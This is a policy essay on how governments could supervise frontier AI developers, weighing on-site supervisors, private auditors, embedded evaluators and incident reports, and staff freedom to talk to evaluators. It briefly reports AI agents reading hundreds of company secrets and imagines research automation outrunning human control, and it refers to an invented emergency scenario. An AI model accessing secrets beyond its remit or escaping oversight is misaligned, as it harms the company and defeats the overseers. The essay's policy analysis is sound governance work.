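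These measures would matter much more if the emergency were the speed of AI research. In one scenario from Wasil and colleagues, a developer's models accelerate its research tenfold until its staff can no longer follow or control the work. No model escapes from a test, and there may be no obvious day on which to raise the alarm. Officials would need a record of the trend over many months and a threshold for acting. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to publish some figures on automated research, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that neither company has proposed thresholds at which those figures would trigger limits.

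## Who should hold this information, and what are the objections?

A developer could keep its model register, test results and drill records in its own files until officials asked for them. It could also open them to a private auditor, or the government could employ supervisors who follow each company all year. The choice affects how soon officials would have the records in an emergency and whether anyone would notice that something was missing, even if officials might end up with the same documents in every case.

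### The case for a government supervisor

Wills would begin with a law forbidding certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision. Supervisors could then require regular reports on the developer's work, safety measures and test results. They could also read internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at every level, all without opening a formal investigation.

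Supervisors would have a lot of discretion over how to use what they learned. Wills suggests that at first they might only pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they later found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's license.

With this access, supervisors could learn about models that a company uses only internally and about abilities it has not announced. The government seems to have lacked this kind of information in July 2026. Supervisors could also go easier on companies that volunteer information, which would give developers a reason to report bad news early. But that only works if companies trust the government to treat them leniently, and in June officials forced two of Anthropic's models offline even though the company had already told them a good deal about its models.

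In his longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Wills recommends supervision only when three conditions hold: no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, supervision can achieve it, and the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion. He thinks frontier AI meets all three. The first is the hardest to establish, because governments have barely tried other kinds of regulation on AI companies.

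### Does a supervisor need an office in the building?

In an essay on LessWrong, Bennett argues that strict oversight of AI companies depends more on broad rights to information, a steady flow of it, and staff who know one company well than on inspectors with permanent desks there. He calls the combination of these three "dedicated continuous supervision". People often picture strict oversight as on-site inspectors, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors, who keep offices at US nuclear power plants. Bennett calls this picture powerful but somewhat misleading.

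It helps to have supervisors on site at a nuclear plant because it is a physical process, but they can follow most of what a bank does remotely. The OCC stations staff permanently at large banks, while British regulators tend not to, according to Bennett. He expects AI to be more like banking. Supervisors might need to visit mainly to study a model's internal workings without its weights leaving the company.

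The natural experiment on bank examinations that Tarullo cites is some evidence for inspecting in person. It doesn't quite test the value of stationing inspectors on site, since examiners can visit a bank without being based there. But an inspector who spends time with the engineers is more likely to hear about something like the agents' messages at OpenAI than one who reads reports in Washington.

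Bennett finds full, dedicated continuous supervision only in nuclear power and finance. It is expensive, so it makes sense only where accidents are very damaging and there are few companies to watch. The United States has 54 nuclear power plants and eight banking groups under the most intensive supervision, and Bennett counts three to six American companies at the AI frontier. He also admits that the nuclear and banking regimes may partly result from political history, and that nuclear power may be regulated more heavily than its harms justify.

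A rough estimate suggests that the cost of supervising AI developers would be manageable. If the government assigned 20 people to each of six developers, it would need 120 supervisors. O'Brien and colleagues budgeted about $8 million a year for a 15-person reporting office. At the same cost per person, 120 supervisors would cost about $64 million a year, less than the $100 million a year that the Great American AI Act would authorize for CAISI. Bank regulators usually charge the companies they supervise, and an AI supervisor could do the same. Finding 120 qualified people would probably be harder than paying them.

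### The alternatives

The table compares supervision with four other arrangements. The entries on speed and independence are judgments.

| Arrangement | Speed in an emergency | Independence from the developer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports alone | Fast if the developer recognizes the incident | Low; the developer decides what to report | About $8 million a year for a central office |
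| Power to demand information once a crisis starts | Slow at first; officials have to learn whom and what to ask | High, but officials have little to check answers against | Almost nothing until officials use it |
| Voluntary access | Fast while the company cooperates | Low; the company sets the terms | Companies and evaluators share it |
| Private auditors | Fairly fast, if they may talk to officials | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Mostly the developers' |
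| Government supervisors | Probably fastest | High, unless the company captures them | Perhaps $64 million a year for six developers |

Incident reports are cheap, but a developer can report only what it has understood, which in OpenAI's case in July was too little.

A power to question developers only once a crisis begins would be the least intrusive choice, and the 2008 crisis gives it some support. Officials rescued AIG about as fast as Citigroup, which they knew far better. But the first loan to AIG was far too small, and officials at least knew that AIG was the company in trouble. With the same power in July 2026, they would not have known which developer to question.

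Private auditors could build knowledge in advance without a new government agency. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors examine a developer as a whole, including its internal use of models, its security and how it makes safety decisions. Auditors would see model internals, training processes and governance records, and interview staff. The proposal describes four levels of assurance. The first is roughly the best that auditors do today. The second gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's word, and is a near-term goal for the leading developers. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

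Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors partly because they doubt that governments alone have enough expertise, staff and speed. The worry is reasonable, but several of the paper's many authors work for organizations that assess AI companies, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have a stake in who does the auditing.

The proposal deals well with the problem that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. Each finding would list the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, look again after an incident or a new release, and monitor fast-changing systems automatically. An official who consulted the audit in an emergency would at least know which parts were still valid.

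Auditors also need protection from the companies that hire them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, work on standard terms and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They want a separate body, modeled on the one that oversees US financial auditors, with power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

Governments could combine these arrangements. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI, proposes that a government body examine developers directly and accredit private verifiers. Developers would choose some of their verifiers, and the government would assign others. The government could also order a verifier to examine a particular concern, which might give officials technical help at short notice. Lawfare discusses a supervised industry body like FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for securities brokers under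 Securities and Exchange Commission oversight. Such a body could pay industry salaries, but in an emergency officials would have to go through an organization that the developers belong to.

### What developers offer voluntarily

The current US approach relies mostly on private auditors and promises. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). Duball describes the result as self-regulation focused on independent audits and internal controls (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On 3 December, the administration and the companies set deadlines for the accord's four main goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month.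 They also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

OpenAI has gone further by letting outsiders work inside the company. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first four groups.

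Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail:

- **Access:** Its staff get six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides.
- **Independence:** Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI has to approve the people it sends.
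- **Publication:** OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. It can reveal which requests OpenAI refused.
- **Full findings:** The unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Transluce itself says this is not comparable to employee-level access. Apollo Research has a longer pilot, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. It can publicly explain the limits on its work (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

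These embedded evaluators will see things that an outside tester cannot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's pilots because they are voluntary, but concludes that they do not meet Altman's pledge.

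For an emergency decision, the main shortcoming is that none of the terms Transluce lists provides for sending anything to the government. A board committee might report an alarming finding to officials, but it might spend the weekend taking legal advice first. The timing is also a weakness, because Transluce's six weeks would be over by the invented emergency of 5 March 2027, and officials would depend on the follow-up it plans for early 2027 having begun.

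### Can employees speak to outside evaluators?

An evaluator inside a company learns much more if the company's employees can talk freely. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read its internal Slack messages. Apollo Research's staff can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

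Bank supervisors start from a stronger position. Bennett notes that financial supervisors can require staff to hold business conversations on company email or phone services, so that supervisors can check them later. Bankers can still talk in person without leaving a record.

The rules on speaking to evaluators became a public issue in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to review it. The two sides give very different accounts of the dismissals.

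ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face. It has not published details of the violations.

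*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes the researchers' response, which they gave in a four-page letter and separate posts. They denied leaking to the press or doing anything wrong in their dealings with METR. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected orally, but not in writing, to how Korbak communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said the company's stated reason was access to an executive's email. According to Wang, OpenAI had granted that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on a request to remove it. Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material with other companies.

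Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company may have good reasons to dismiss someone who mishandles confidential information, and not to publish the details. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to narrow auditors' access. METR was among the four groups in November, so OpenAI did not end the work, but outsiders cannot tell whether METR's access is narrower than it would have been without the dismissals.

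Even if OpenAI's account is correct, an employee who cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator are allowed will probably say less. The letter claims that the dismissals and the talk about them had already made colleagues afraid to speak, though the evidence for this is the researchers' own impression. OpenAI says its policy on raising concerns bans retaliation and recognizes employees' right to report to government agencies. The federal agencies it names deal with matters such as labor relations and securities, not dangerous models. But the policy also names the office of California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, which protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. A law that created an AI supervisor could go further by giving all employees a clear right to answer the supervisor's questions, so that they would not have to guess what they may say during an emergency.

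### Could a supervisor keep secrets and stay independent?

Wills accepts that hackers would target supervisors. Supervisors would not need to hold the most valuable secret, a model's weights, because they could examine the model at the developer's offices, as Bennett suggests. Brundage and colleagues would let only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

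The developer could also keep its own logs, as large banks keep their own records of insured deposits. Some of the information in a supervisor's files would still be dangerous if it leaked, especially any list of gaps in a company's monitoring. It would probably be safer for officials to read that list at the company, even if this delayed them by a few hours in an emergency. A company's own systems are not perfectly safe either. In July, OpenAI's agents read hundreds of secrets stored in the company's systems.

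Capture is a harder problem because few people have the skills to supervise a frontier developer, and developers can pay them much more than the government can. Bennett thinks capture is worse under supervision than under other kinds of regulation, because supervisors have wide discretion and use much of it in secret.

Wills's remedies, as Bennett lists them, include moving supervisors to another company at least every five years, making them wait several years before joining a company they supervised, comparing companies on the same issue, and appointing a devil's advocate. Bank supervisors already use some of these, though rotation leaves them less familiar with each bank. A waiting period could backfire in AI. AI specialists might never join the government if doing so barred them from a handful of developers, whereas a bank examiner can still work for hundreds of other banks.

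Wills hopes that public service and real influence will attract good people despite lower pay. The FDIC's struggle to fill its large-bank examiner posts in New York gives little reason for optimism. Private auditors can offer better salaries, but a developer that dislikes an auditor's questions can usually switch to another auditor, which it cannot do with its supervisor.

Critics also worry that the supervisor's job would keep growing. Once an agency has people inside AI companies, legislators may want them to check for privacy violations or discrimination as well. Wills would limit the mandate to the most serious risks. Bennett would give other problems to other regulators but concedes that this is "easier said than done". The pressure is already visible in private auditing, where Brundage and colleagues include addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm among the risks to cover. These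 harms are real, but an agency that has to monitor them will have less time to practice for a model escape. A narrow statute might keep the job from expanding. The banking agencies' recent cuts show that leaders can also shrink a supervisor's job, though not necessarily sensibly.

### Who would be left out?

Small developers could struggle with the paperwork of supervision. This objection has the best-tested answer of any, because bank regulators have long exempted smaller firms from their most demanding reports. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that AI laws should apply to large developers as companies rather than to particular models or uses. A startup that built a product on someone else's model would then have no new duties.

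The FRONTIER Act adds a middle tier. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, a developer that earns over $50 million and spends $1 billion or more on development would need an outsider to certify that it follows its own safety framework. Only the very largest developers would need a licensed assessor to judge whether their frameworks were adequate.

Any threshold leaves some companies just below it, and the banks that failed in March 2023 were just below theirs. Bennett adds that AI abilities have historically become cheaper to reproduce, so more companies may become capable of causing an emergency. Supervisors could ask the smaller ones for very little, such as a night telephone number and a list of their strongest models, and still reach them.

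Foreign developers and open-weight models leave a bigger gap. A US supervisor could not send staff into a Chinese company, and nobody can keep a register of every computer running a model that anyone can download. Bennett suggests that international bodies check national supervisors against common standards, as they do in nuclear power and banking. He thinks a single global supervisor is unlikely.

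Without an agreement, officials can still download and test open-weight models themselves. They could also use results from supervised companies as an early warning, because cheaper models may later be able to carry out attacks that only leading private models can manage today. This works only if cheaper models keep catching up as they have in the past, and officials still would not know who was behind a particular attack. Supervising domestic developers is useful if much of the danger comes from them, as it did in July, but it is weak evidence that a country is safe.

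### Misuse of the emergency power

A supervisor would know each company's weaknesses, and a government could use that knowledge against a company it disliked. The June shutdown followed months of conflict with Anthropic over military use, although a White House adviser denied that the two were connected. With a supervisor's files, officials could have found a plausible reason to order a shutdown at any time.

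The best reply is that governments can already misuse their power without a supervisor. The Commerce Department needed only existing export controls to issue the June order. Lawfare reports that the White House later put similar pressure on OpenAI, and that the government lifted both sets of restrictions after informal negotiations. Creating a supervisor could still add to the danger.

Congress could reduce the danger by having different people collect the information and issue the order. The systemic risk exception does this in part by requiring two boards to agree, whereas the FRONTIER Act would leave the decision to the Commerce Secretary. Boards offer less protection if the President can remove their members, as may now be the case at the FDIC.

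A judge would also need to see how the government had treated other developers. If three companies' models had the same dangerous capability and officials suspended only one, the supervisor's confidential test results might be the only proof that the other two had it. Congress could require officials to give the court those results under seal, including the ones for competitors.
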